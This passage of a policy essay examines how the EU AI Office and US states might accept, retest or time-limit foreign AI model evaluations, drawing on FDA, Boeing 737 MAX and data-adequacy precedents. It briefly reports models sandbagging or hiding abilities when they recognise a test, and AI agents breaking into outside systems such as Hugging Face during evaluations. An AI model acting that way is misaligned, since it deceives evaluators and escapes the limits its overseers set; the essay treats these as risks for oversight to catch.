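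A regulator gains less from keeping the decision at home if it cannot decide well. The FDA could judge Slovakia's inspectors because it employed inspectors of its own. A body with no AI testers can check that a report lists 30 attempts, but it may not notice that the simulated network was unrealistically easy. Conditional recognition seems to suit a regulator that has some testers and wants to get more from them. It is much less useful to a regulator that hopes to avoid hiring any, as most US states do. California might eventually ask one of its designated expert auditors to check a foreign report, but it would then depend on the auditor's judgement as well as the tester's.

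The decision also raises a question of accountability. Nicolaïdis asked in *Balancing benefits and costs* who is ultimately accountable when a product approved by a foreign authority harms someone. Accountability is clearer when recognition rests on written terms rather than general trust. After an attack on a hospital, members of the European Parliament could ask the responsible commissioner why the rule allowed only 72 hours and whether the report complied. They still could not summon the foreign testers, but the commissioner would have made the choices they would most want to question.

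### Pressure to say yes

A regulator may be free to refuse recognition and still face pressure to grant it. The 2017 annex put the FDA in this position. The EU kept requiring batch tests of medicines imported from the United States while any member state was still waiting for approval, as RAPS's *US-EU Agreement on GMP Inspections Adds 5 More Member States* reported in 2018. American exporters therefore had a financial interest in the FDA approving all 28 authorities. The agreement also allowed termination if the FDA had not finished by 15 July 2019, according to RAPS's *Germany joins EU-US GMP mutual recognition pact*, although the date could move. The FDA approved Slovakia four days before the deadline.

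The FDA may have approved a weak inspectorate to save the agreement. But Slovakia's approval was narrow, which suggests a more careful compromise in which the FDA formally approved the inspectorate but committed itself to very little. The dates fit both readings. In either case, the option of partial recognition probably helped, because an official who can approve one kind of factory does not have to choose between endangering patients and offending a government.

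Pressure over AI could be much stronger. The American government cares where its companies can sell, and in August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. If CAISI passed an American model and the AI Office refused to accept the test, Washington could treat the refusal as a trade barrier. Precise terms would help the Office defend its decision, since "you stopped after 24 hours" is easier to say to an ally than "we do not trust you", but they would not help much if the ally did not care about the reason.

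The form of the arrangement also matters. A regulator that sets its own conditions, as California did, has no obligation to any foreign government to grant approval. A mutual agreement creates expectations, and Nicolaïdis and Shaffer note that such agreements can require a party to justify a refusal. They also observe that the EU tends to set the terms in negotiations because others want access to its market. That advantage would help the EU less with the United States, which can withhold the models themselves, than with a small country.

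### Whether the conditions cost as much as testing

Detailed terms take work to enforce, and at some point a regulator would do better to run the test itself. Suppose the AI Office needs 40 staff-weeks to assess a foreign laboratory, three to check each report, and 15 to run an equivalent test at home. These figures are invented and leave out the cost of building the home laboratory. On these figures, recognition saves 12 staff-weeks per report, which makes up for the time spent on the assessment by the fourth report.

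Factory inspections change slowly, so an assessment of an inspectorate can stay useful for years, but AI tests become outdated much faster. If the AI Office had to repeat its assessment every year and received three relevant reports a year, recognition would take 49 staff-weeks a year and testing at home would take 45. With ten reports a year, recognition would take 70 staff-weeks and testing at home 150. UK AISI has evaluated roughly ten models a year, although not all of those tests concerned hacking.

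The regulator can reduce its workload by assessing each laboratory's general competence thoroughly and each new test only lightly, much as the FDA did with inspectorates. It would have far fewer bodies to assess than the FDA did, since the international network has ten members and only some of them run demanding tests. A good laboratory could still introduce a bad test, which the duty to report changes is meant to catch.

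Several regulators could also share one assessment. If California, New York and Illinois each assessed UK AISI separately, they would spend a total of 120 staff-weeks in the example to learn much the same thing. A single state that expected two relevant reports a year would spend 46 staff-weeks on recognition, against 30 on doing its own testing. It would use the least staff time by reading the British reports as information and putting its questions to the developer.

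## Keeping the right to retest

A regulator can accept foreign test results by default and still keep the power to retest a model. It might pick models at random, so that foreign testers never know which of their reports it will check, or retest only when it has a reason to doubt a result. A laboratory can satisfy every written condition and still test badly, and repeating its tests is the most direct way to find out.

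The European Union already has most of the legal powers it would need. It is much less certain that it has the people.

### Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce three articles of the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models.

| Article | What the Commission may do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep, and other information it needs to check compliance | Whenever it is assessing compliance |
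| 92 | Evaluate the model itself or through independent experts, and demand access for that purpose | If the information from Article 91 is not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk at EU level |
| 93 | Require the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Where necessary and appropriate; an order to reduce a systemic risk has to follow an evaluation that raised serious concern |

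Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before their release, and that a developer that refuses access faces a fine of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million.

These powers seem to allow a retest for cause. If a developer submits a British report and the AI Office finds it inadequate, the Office can run its own test. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 92*, also lets the Office investigate systemic risks "in particular" after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, which suggests that it need not wait for an alert. Random retests are harder to justify under these powers. The Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and must state the purpose and reasons for each request for access. Random selection alone is a weak reason. A published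 programme for sampling the most capable models would probably be enough, but no court has considered the question.

A recognition agreement could also take these powers away by accident. The EU's international agreements bind its institutions and rank above ordinary EU legislation. If the EU promised not to repeat British tests, as chemical regulators promise not to repeat one another's animal studies, a developer could argue that the promise overrode Article 92. To prevent this, the agreement would have to reserve the power explicitly.

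### What access the Commission can demand

The European Commission adopted the rules for these evaluations on 20 July 2026 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which is final and binding. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the powers themselves took effect.

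The AI Act mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The regulation is much more detailed. The Commission may ask for the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. It may also ask for access to the computers that host the model, the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it is running, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can set a deadline and minimum speeds, and make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers do.

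The Commission can appoint outside experts from a standing list or directly from the scientific panel. When it judges their independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. The regulation does not require experts to be based in the EU. UK AISI might be a candidate, but its access agreements with the leading developers would be a reason for caution, and it would be a poor choice to retest its own work.

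In April 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, commented on the draft in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026). Uuk welcomed the access to weights because testing through an interface can miss some risks. A model might deliberately do badly on a test, which testers call sandbagging. METR had called its preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model "not robust to sandbagging", and Uuk concluded that testers without access to the model's internal reasoning could not have detected sandbagging.

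The final text keeps the broad access and adds a requirement that experts declare their interests, which the institute had found missing from the draft. The institute also wanted evaluation periods that matched a model's complexity and risk, but the Commission still sets the time in each decision. Finally, the institute wanted explicit access to versions of a model without safeguards. The regulation doesn't mention such versions, although employee-level access and a ban on constraints that "materially impede" an evaluation probably cover them.

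The institute also asked the Commission to publish a summary of each evaluation's findings, but the regulation does not require it to. A retest would therefore give the Commission evidence that the European Parliament might not see. Members could question the officials who ran the test, but only if they knew it had taken place.

### How the AI Office has used its powers

As of early December 2026, the AI Office does not appear to have carried out an Article 92 evaluation. Its first formal step was to ask developers for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent these requests on 24 August, with additional questions for developers whose models pose systemic risk.

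The Commission's tone hardened in September, after incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems during tests. Its spokesperson, Regnier, said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the incidents as the first real trial of the rules. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about them. The Act puts questions before tests, so starting with questions is not evidence that the Office is unable to test.

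Other EU bodies do test models. The cybersecurity agency ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre are testing Chinese open-weight models alongside American and European ones (Stanciuc, 2026, *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*). Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the testers needed no permission or legal order. This also weakens Article 93, because a developer cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded.

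It is unclear how many people the AI Office could assign to a retest. In 2025 the Commission said the whole Office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and people who promote the use of AI. It does not seem to have published the number who test models. Mätzler reports that it has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. In October, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) described growing doubts about whether regulators have the resources to enforce the Act.

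### Hungary's proposal for teams inside laboratories

Hungary would go beyond occasional tests. In October 2026 it published an informal discussion paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts. The team would join developers' work while a model was still being developed and tested, assess the model's risks, and slow or stop its development if necessary (Bede, 2026, *Tanács Zoltán*). On 1 December the Hungarian science and technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, said in Brussels that developers' voluntary commitments were not enough.

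Article 92 already allows the Commission to demand the same access that a developer's employees have, so the proposal would add little to what testers can see on a given day. It would mainly add more time with the model and a power to intervene earlier. A permanent team would notice when a developer trained a model further after a foreign test, while an official in Brussels might learn of it only from a product announcement. Article 93 lets the Commission keep a model off the European market, but it doesn't mention stopping the model's development.

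That second addition would be very hard to enforce against a company in San Francisco. The EU can set conditions for selling in Europe, but the US government would probably resist a European team with the power to halt American research. A permanent team might also grow too close to its hosts. A version without the power to stop development seems more realistic, and the AI Office has shown some interest in the general idea. The European Commission's *Call for participants* seeks experts for a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk.

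### The Boeing 737 MAX

European aviation regulators have used this kind of reserved power against the United States, in a case where relying on American approval went badly wrong.

The EU and the United States accept most of each other's work on aircraft safety under an agreement in force since 2011. The authority in the manufacturer's home country certifies a new aircraft. The other authority then "validates" it, concentrating on new features, differences between the two sets of rules and matters it considers especially important for safety. It otherwise accepts the first authority's finding that the aircraft complies. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, having left many of the checks to Boeing employees. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) validated the aircraft later that month.

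The MAX had new software, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too steeply. It relied on one sensor at a time. On 29 October 2018, a false reading set it off on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people.

At this point EASA had reason to look again, but it adopted the FAA's response of telling pilots how to recognise and handle the fault. In December 2018, an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The public learned of that estimate a year later. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people.

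The FAA said the next day that the aircraft was still airworthy. EASA grounded it on 12 March without waiting for the FAA, which grounded it on 13 March.

EASA then set four conditions for letting the MAX fly in Europe again. EASA had to approve Boeing's design changes itself, without delegating to the FAA. It also had to complete its own broader review, which covered MCAS, the rest of the flight controls and how pilots respond to alarms. Investigators had to understand both crashes well enough, and pilots had to have adequate training. European test pilots flew the modified aircraft in September 2020. The FAA cleared it that November, and EASA followed ten weeks later, on 27 January 2021.

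The two authorities agreed on most but not all of the changes. EASA let pilots disconnect a stall warning that was shaking the controls by mistake, because the shaking could distract them in an emergency. It also temporarily banned some high-precision landing approaches and got Boeing to work on another way of cross-checking the sensors.

The agreement between the EU and the United States survived, but Europe relied on the FAA less than before. EASA told the European Parliament that it would examine American projects more closely and more independently, and it took a larger part in reviewing the Boeing 777X, a new long-haul aircraft.

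To a supporter of recognition, this shows that a regulator can accept foreign approvals for years and still take back the decision within two days. But EASA could do so because it already employed experienced engineers and test pilots to certify Airbus aircraft. The Decoder notes that Europe has no frontier AI companies of its own, and the AI Office would have to maintain comparable expertise mainly to check work done elsewhere.

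The 737 MAX stayed grounded until EASA was satisfied, which gave Boeing a strong reason to cooperate. But an AI model normally stays on sale during a retest. The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, only if the matter is urgent and there is initial evidence that the developer broke the Act. Doubts about a foreign test would not be enough, because a badly run test is not an infringement by the developer.

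The original approval is less reassuring. A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, including EASA, reported in October 2019 that Boeing's certification documents had not presented MCAS as one complete function, and that the FAA had known too little about it. A European reviewer who trusted those documents had little reason to examine MCAS more closely, and EASA used its power to start again only after 346 people had died.

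### Why random retests find little

Random retests could in principle catch a bad test before anyone is hurt. Suppose the AI Office accepts foreign results on 20 models a year, and the tester missed a dangerous ability in 10 percent of them. Each model has a one-in-four chance of a retest, and a retest finds a missed ability 80 percent of the time.

Each model has a 10 percent chance of having a defective result, the Office retests 25 percent of models, and a retest finds a defect 80 percent of the time when there is one. The chance of finding a defect in any one model's result is therefore 0.10 × 0.25 × 0.80, or 2 percent. Over 20 models, the chance of finding at least one defect in a year is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent. If the Office retested every model, the chance would be 1 − 0.92²⁰, or about 81 percent. Much of the remaining 19 percent is the chance that there is no defect to find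 that year.

With a 33 percent chance of finding a defect each year, the Office would wait three years on average for its first discovery. By then, developers would have replaced their models several times. An agency that accepted 1,000 results a year and retested a quarter of them would find about 20 defects, assuming the same error rates, and would soon learn which laboratories were careless. Random inspection works for goods that arrive in large numbers, but there are very few frontier models.

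A few clean retests also provide little reassurance. If the Office retests five models and finds no defects, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the share of reports with a detectable defect extends up to about 52 percent.

Random checks may still make testers more careful. A laboratory that issues a defective report has a 20 percent chance of being caught (0.25 × 0.80) and could then lose its recognised status. That might deter laboratories from cutting corners to save money, but it would not prevent honest mistakes.

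The 80 percent figure is also optimistic if the retest copies the foreign method. A model that recognises a test and hides its ability could fool both laboratories in the same way. If half the defects were of this kind and the retest missed them, it would find at most 40 percent of all defects, and the yearly chance of finding any would fall from 33 to about 18 percent. Access to weights and other internal information matters because it lets the second tester do more than repeat the first one's work.

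### What should trigger a retest

The AI Office could do much better by choosing which results to retest. Suppose it picks the five reports that look most doubtful, and each has a 30 percent chance of being defective, compared with about 3 percent for each of the other 15. The overall rate is still 10 percent. Each retest now has a 24 percent chance of finding a defect, and five retests have a 75 percent chance of finding at least one, which is nearly as high as the chance from retesting all 20.

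A change to the model after the foreign test is perhaps the clearest reason to retest, and an implausible result is another. GPT-6.2 Astra can take over UK AISI's hardened network, so if a laboratory reported that its successor could not, a weak test or deliberate underperformance by the model would be the more likely explanation. The Office should also examine reassuring reports more closely than alarming ones, especially where the result falls just below the level at which the Office would act, or where the developer had first approached another tester.

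Incidents are an obvious reason to retest, as they were in aviation, but the Office has to hear about them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a hacking evaluation. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argues that the Act required a report of that incident but may not require reports of future ones. According to Mätzler, the Office has also opened channels for whistleblowers, for complaints and for companies that build products on other developers' models. Reports through any of these channels could raise doubts about a test.

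The Lion Air crash was a trigger for EASA to retest, but it accepted the American explanation. To guard against that, the AI Office could commit in advance to retesting after certain events unless it published a reason not to. It should probably also keep one or two random retests a year, because a developer or tester who knows the list of triggers can try to avoid them.

### When retesting costs more than it saves

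A regulator that retests often enough would save effort by ignoring foreign results and running every test itself. The table shows where that happens for 20 models a year, using the invented staffing figures given earlier for conditional recognition: 40 staff-weeks to assess a foreign laboratory, three to check each report and 15 to run a test at home.

| Policy | Chance of finding a defective foreign result | Staff-weeks a year |
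|---|---|---|
| Accept all 20 reports, no retests | None | 100 |
| Retest about five at random | 33% | 175 |
| Retest the five most doubtful | 75% | 175 |
| Retest about ten at random | 56% | 250 |
| Retest all 20 | 81% | 400 |
| Ignore foreign reports and test all 20 at home | Not applicable | 300 |

On these figures, recognition saves work with 13 retests a year (295 staff-weeks) but not with 14. The objection therefore holds against retesting nearly everything, but not against retesting a well-chosen quarter.

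The table leaves out the cost of keeping a laboratory, so the savings are smaller than it shows. A regulator needs people who can test for hacking, biological weapons and manipulation whether it retests five models or 20, and it cannot wait until a doubt arises to hire them.

Partial retests could recover some of the savings. Suppose a foreign laboratory reports that a model failed all 40 of its attempts to take over a network, when a competent tester would succeed half the time. Three attempts by the home regulator would have about an 88 percent chance of exposing the error (1 − 0.5³). Smaller errors take more attempts to detect. If the true success rate is 10 percent, the regulator needs 22 attempts for a 90 percent chance of seeing a success. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost UK AISI $168. At that price, 22 attempts would cost less than $4,000, provided the foreign laboratory lent its network.

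### A right that nobody can use

The opposite objection is that the regulator will hardly ever retest, and that the reserved power will mainly make recognition look safer than it is. The AI Office's record so far lends this some support. Before August it depended on what developers offered, as the wait for access to Mythos showed. Since then it has had wide formal powers but is not known to have carried out an evaluation under them. Four months is too short a time to conclude that it will never use these powers, but the possibility of a retest will not deter a foreign laboratory that does not expect one.

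Time may be the hardest constraint. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra less than 11 weeks after it released GPT-6 Astra. If the AI Office took three months to consult the Board, obtain access, appoint experts and run the tests, its findings on the first model would arrive after the second was on sale. They would still show whether the foreign laboratory was reliable, but they would come too late to protect users of the first model. A standing list of experts would save some of those weeks, since the Commission can select from it without a new procedure.

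The implementing regulation lets the Commission reopen proceedings it has closed against a developer if it later finds that it relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. A reassuring British report that persuades the Commission to close a case therefore need not settle it permanently.

US states have much less testing power to reserve. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois do not appear to let officials demand a model for testing, so a state could retest only the version any paying customer can use, with its safeguards on. A state's legislature would have to create a power to test before the state could have a right to retest in the European sense.

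## Sunset clauses and withdrawal of recognition

A state that cannot retest a model can still limit how long it relies on foreign tests. It can add a sunset clause, so that recognition ends on a set date unless the state renews it. Or it can grant recognition indefinitely and keep the power to revoke it.

A sunset clause makes recognition of foreign AI evaluations lapse unless its supporters gather a majority to renew it and explain why the foreign tests still deserve trust. Without the clause, the state can still withdraw recognition, but critics have to gather the majority, and recognition continues if nobody acts.

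Suppose California recognises British hacking tests by statute. A few years later, each of the two houses and the governor has a 60 percent chance of opposing the arrangement, independently of the others. If the statute has no expiry date, revocation needs all three to oppose recognition, ignoring veto overrides, so recognition survives with a probability of 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 percent. With the same opinions but an expiry date, recognition survives only if all three favour renewal, which has a probability of 0.4³, or about 6 percent.

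Michael Dorf worried that a legislature may find it hard to revoke rules that outsiders can change. An expiry date removes most of that difficulty and gives legislators and journalists a known date on which to ask questions. But it also lets a single legislative chamber end an arrangement that most elected officials support. That is a real drawback, though it seems acceptable when voters have no say over the foreign testers.

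### The expiry date on British data protection

Companies can most easily send personal data from the EU to another country if the European Commission has found that the country protects such data adequately. This finding is a form of equivalence. The Commission adopted two such findings for the United Kingdom on 28 June 2021, one under the EU's general data-protection law and one for law enforcement. According to the Commission's *Data protection* (2021), they were the first to contain a sunset clause, which would end them automatically after four years. The Commission could also intervene sooner if British standards fell.

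British law still matched EU law in 2021, but the Commission expected it to change after Brexit. The British government introduced a data bill in October 2024, late in the four-year term, and Parliament passed it in June 2025. On 24 June, three days before the finding was due to expire, the European Commission (2025) extended it to 27 December. It renewed the finding on 19 December. According to EUbusiness, the new decisions run until 27 December 2031, with a review after four years.

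When the European Commission renewed its finding in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2574* (2025), it examined the British amendments one by one, including a new legal ground for using data without weighing the individual's interests each time. It also widened the finding to cover data used for immigration control, which it had left out in 2021, because Britain had since changed the relevant law.

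Even so, the law firm Lewis Silkin's *EU Santa delivers expected, but still welcome, gift of adequacy this Christmas* (2025) described the renewal as expected, and the second term is 50% longer than the first. The sunset clause made officials review the decision, but the Commission decided on renewal with the approval of the member states' representatives, and the European Parliament had no vote.

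### The Schrems judgments

The Commission's findings that the United States protected personal data adequately had no expiry date, and the Court of Justice invalidated two of them. The Commission made the first, on the Safe Harbour scheme, in July 2000. Maximillian Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user, later complained to the Irish data-protection authority that US law did not protect his data from the American government. The authority rejected the complaint, partly because of the Commission's finding. The Court declared the finding invalid in October 2015, more than 15 years after it was made.

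The replacement, Privacy Shield, lasted four years. The Court of Justice of the European Union struck it down because it found that US surveillance programmes went beyond what was strictly necessary and that Europeans could not enforce their rights against US authorities in court (*The Court of Justice invalidates Decision 2016/1250*, 2020). Companies could still send data under standard contract clauses, which the Court upheld in the same judgment. In 2023 the Commission recognised US protection for a third time, again with no expiry date.

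A four-year sunset clause would have made the Commission defend Safe Harbour in 2004, 2008 and 2012. The Commission might well have renewed it each time, given that it approved Privacy Shield after the EU's top court struck down Safe Harbour. The judges had no trade relationship to protect, so they could reach a conclusion the Commission had reasons to avoid.

But a court has to wait for someone to sue. Schrems could point to his own data on American servers, while a European worried about cyberattacks would find it much harder to show that a lenient British test had affected them personally. Litigation is therefore a poor substitute for an expiry date on AI tests, though it could be a useful supplement.

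### Two Swiss lapses

Switzerland lost EU recognition twice in two years, and in neither case does the EU appear to have found fault with Swiss supervisors.

The first case concerned stock exchanges. EU investment firms must generally trade shares on EU venues or on foreign exchanges the Commission considers equivalent. In 2017 the Commission granted Switzerland equivalence for only one year and made an extension depend on progress towards a "framework agreement" on the country's wider relations with the EU, according to the think tank Bruegel. It later renewed equivalence until 30 June 2019. On 18 June it judged progress "insufficient", as Agence Europe reported, and then let equivalence lapse. The International Bar Association's *Brexit* described the loss as the punishment for failing to agree.

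The Swiss had prepared for the lapse and, from 1 July, barred EU venues from trading certain Swiss shares, according to the Federal Department of Finance's *FDF activates protective measure to protect stock exchange infrastructure* (2019). Once those shares stopped trading in the EU, the EU rule no longer kept European firms away from the Swiss exchange. Global Investor's *Stuck in neutral* put the main Swiss exchange's share of trading in large Swiss companies at about 70 percent before the lapse. EU platforms had competed for the rest and lost that business. Britain's recognition of Swiss exchange rules after it left the EU, described in the exchange operator SIX's *Stock Market Equivalence EU / UK*, suggests that the rules themselves were not the problem.

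Recognition of medical-device certificates between the EU and Switzerland had no fixed end date. It lapsed on 26 May 2021 because the EU's new device rules took full effect that day and the two sides had not updated their agreement to cover them. The EU had refused a full update without the framework agreement. Swiss certificates immediately stopped being valid in the EU, and new medium- and high-risk devices from Switzerland needed a certificate from a body inside the EU.

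The European Commission's *Status of the EU-Switzerland Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA) for Medical Devices* (2021) describes the dispute as "fundamentally a level playing field issue". That description was reasonable, since Swiss firms were selling in the EU's single market and the framework agreement would have settled how Switzerland followed the market's rules. But devices that a Swiss body had properly certified did not become more dangerous when recognition lapsed on 26 May.

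The EU had much less to lose than Switzerland. Switzerland sent 46 percent of its medical-device exports to the EU, while the EU sent only 5 percent of its own to Switzerland, according to the trade article *EU-Switzerland*. The pressure still failed, because the Swiss government broke off the framework talks on the day recognition lapsed. In February 2026, almost five years after the lapse, Chambers and Partners' *Mutual recognition of medical devices between the EU and Switzerland* reported that a new package of agreements might restore recognition.

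An expiry date on the recognition of foreign AI tests would invite trade bargaining. If the EU's recognition of CAISI's results came up for renewal during a tariff dispute, trade negotiators on both sides would want to use it as leverage, whatever the AI Office thought of the tests. A sunset clause could limit the grounds for non-renewal to the quality, independence and openness of the testing, and require published reasons. A government could still invent a technical excuse, but it would have to defend that excuse in public.

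### How long recognition of an AI test should last

Four years was a reasonable time to wait for changes in British data law, but AI tests go out of date much faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), estimates that the length of task that models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. METR defines a task's length as the time it takes a skilled person, and uses the length at which a model succeeds half the time.

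Because the table extrapolates that trend into the future, it also shows what would happen if progress were half as fast.

| Length of the term | Growth in task length, doubling every 3.6 months | Growth at half that speed |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | About 3 times | About 2 times |
| One year | About 10 times | About 3 times |
| Two years | About 100 times | About 10 times |
| Four years | About 10,000 times | About 100 times |

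The figure of 10,000 is not a forecast, but even a hundredfold increase would leave a test from the start of a four-year term badly out of date by the end.

METR's time horizon trend seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, although the task lengths were less certain. It is less clear how well the trend reflects real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on METR's measure with the length of real tasks that models complete inside AI companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend implied. METR's tasks are mostly in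 software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the trend is a better guide to hacking tests than to tests of biological knowledge or manipulation.

Suppose a regulator recognises a test whose hardest task takes a person 100 hours, when the best models can complete 25-hour tasks. Models would need two doublings to reach 100 hours, which would take about seven months at METR's pace and 14 months at half that pace. After that, the regulator could still use the test to identify a weak model, but would learn little from it about how much more dangerous the next strong model is.

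METR's own tests have become outdated about this quickly. It released an expanded set of tasks in January 2026, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the set as nearly saturated. On 8 May METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

A term of six months to a year therefore seems about right for recognition of a particular hacking test. The laboratory that runs it could have a longer term, because the competence and independence of its staff change more slowly. This would also reduce the regulator's work. On the invented staffing figures used earlier, a regulator that received three reports a year and repeated the full 40-staff-week assessment every six months would need 89 staff-weeks a year, about twice the 45 it would need to run the tests itself. If it assessed the laboratory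 every four years and used five staff-weeks every six months to review the test, it would need 29.

Short terms of recognition weaken democratic oversight, because no legislature will seriously debate a single hacking test every six months, so officials would handle the renewals. The legislature could still decide whether to rely on the laboratory at all, since that decision comes up only every few years and doesn't require understanding a scoring rule.

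### Expiry when something changes

A fixed expiry date only roughly predicts when a test will stop being useful. An agreement could instead end recognition when a specified event occurs.

| Recognition ends | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On a fixed date | Everyone can plan for it, and nobody has to prove anything | It ignores what has happened to the models and the tester |
| When the developer releases a new version | The evidence matches the product on sale | Developers release new versions very often |
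| When models outgrow the test | It keeps pace with the technology, fast or slow | Someone has to keep measuring, and a better test may not exist |
| When the tester's mandate or independence changes | It can act before a bad report arrives | Officials may disagree about whether the change matters |

A sunset clause tied to a model version should end reliance on the report for that version without affecting the tester's recognition. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model. GPT-6 Astra had a successor after about 11 weeks. If testing such a model began only at release and took two weeks, the model would lack a valid test for almost a fifth of that time. Testing before release would close this gap where developers allow it.

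A capability trigger is hard to set. If a hacking test lapsed once any model beat it in nine out of ten attempts, UK AISI's Zero Energy network would have met that condition in the report that introduced it, and a regulator might have had no harder test to use. It would make more sense for the trigger to start a search for a replacement while the old test stayed in use for weaker models. The trigger also depends on someone measuring the leading models. METR, which has limited capacity, has listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models for which it has no result.

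Regulators should use judgement when a foreign tester changes. Britain is replacing its data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, with the new Information Commission. EU officials examined the change and concluded that the regulator's role would stay the same, so an automatic trigger would have ended recognition over a reorganisation. Their next review must cover how well British oversight and enforcement work, as Wahl reports in the legal journal eucrim. CAISI's task of guarding American technology against foreign regulation would give the AI Office a much better reason to reconsider recognition than a reorganisation would.

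A trigger that needs an official to decide whether it has occurred is a form of revocation, because recognition continues until the official acts. California's SB 53 obliges officials to revoke a designation once the federal rule weakens, but they must first notice the change. A trigger based on a plain fact, such as the tester losing access to new models, needs no such decision, but it can end recognition over a brief interruption. Under such a trigger, recognition of UK AISI would have ended in September 2026, and regulators would have had to restore it after Washington reversed its request in October. Temporary suspension suits such an interruption better. A fixed expiry date is still worth adding to any of these triggers, in case everyone misses the event.

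### When recognition runs out

An expiry date protects the public only if officials are willing to let recognition lapse. The US Congress set end dates for several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then extended some of them repeatedly, once within minutes of the deadline. Three lapsed in March 2020 when lawmakers could not agree. An understaffed AI regulator would also be tempted to keep renewing recognition, especially if it had stopped testing at home and had no replacement for the foreign laboratory. Renewal should at least depend on new evidence. The laboratory could rerun its test on a model with known abilities, and the regulator could publish what it had checked. The agreement could also allow only one short extension, like the six months the Commission gave Britain.

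Frontier model developers would be less at risk of suddenly losing market access than Swiss device makers were, as long as neither the EU nor California requires approval before sale. If recognition lapsed, a developer would lose convenient evidence and would have to offer something else, much as companies turned to contract clauses after Privacy Shield was invalidated. The risk would be far greater if a government made passing a recognised evaluation a condition of sale.

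The regulator would still face a rush of work. If 20 accepted reports expired on the same day, repeating the tests would take 300 staff-weeks based on the earlier figures, or 30 weeks for a team of ten. Reports could instead expire one at a time, each a year after its test.

Models already on sale need a separate rule. In March 2021, the EU offered Switzerland a transition for existing devices, which the European Commission (2021) said was meant to avoid disrupting supplies. Existing certificates would have stayed valid until May 2024 at the latest, but the two sides never agreed on the offer. Three years is too long for an AI model, which its developer may replace within months. Ninety days might be enough to retest the current version.

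The reason for the lapse should also affect how the regulator treats old results. If the laboratory has lost its independence, the reports it wrote beforehand may still be sound. If someone has found a flaw in the test, every reassuring result from it is in doubt and the regulator should not wait 90 days. If recognition lapsed because of a trade dispute, the models have not changed and the regulator has no safety reason to disturb them.

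Reports of dangerous abilities should not expire. If UK AISI has watched a model take over a network, the model can still do it after the agreement ends, and a developer should not be able to escape the finding by waiting.
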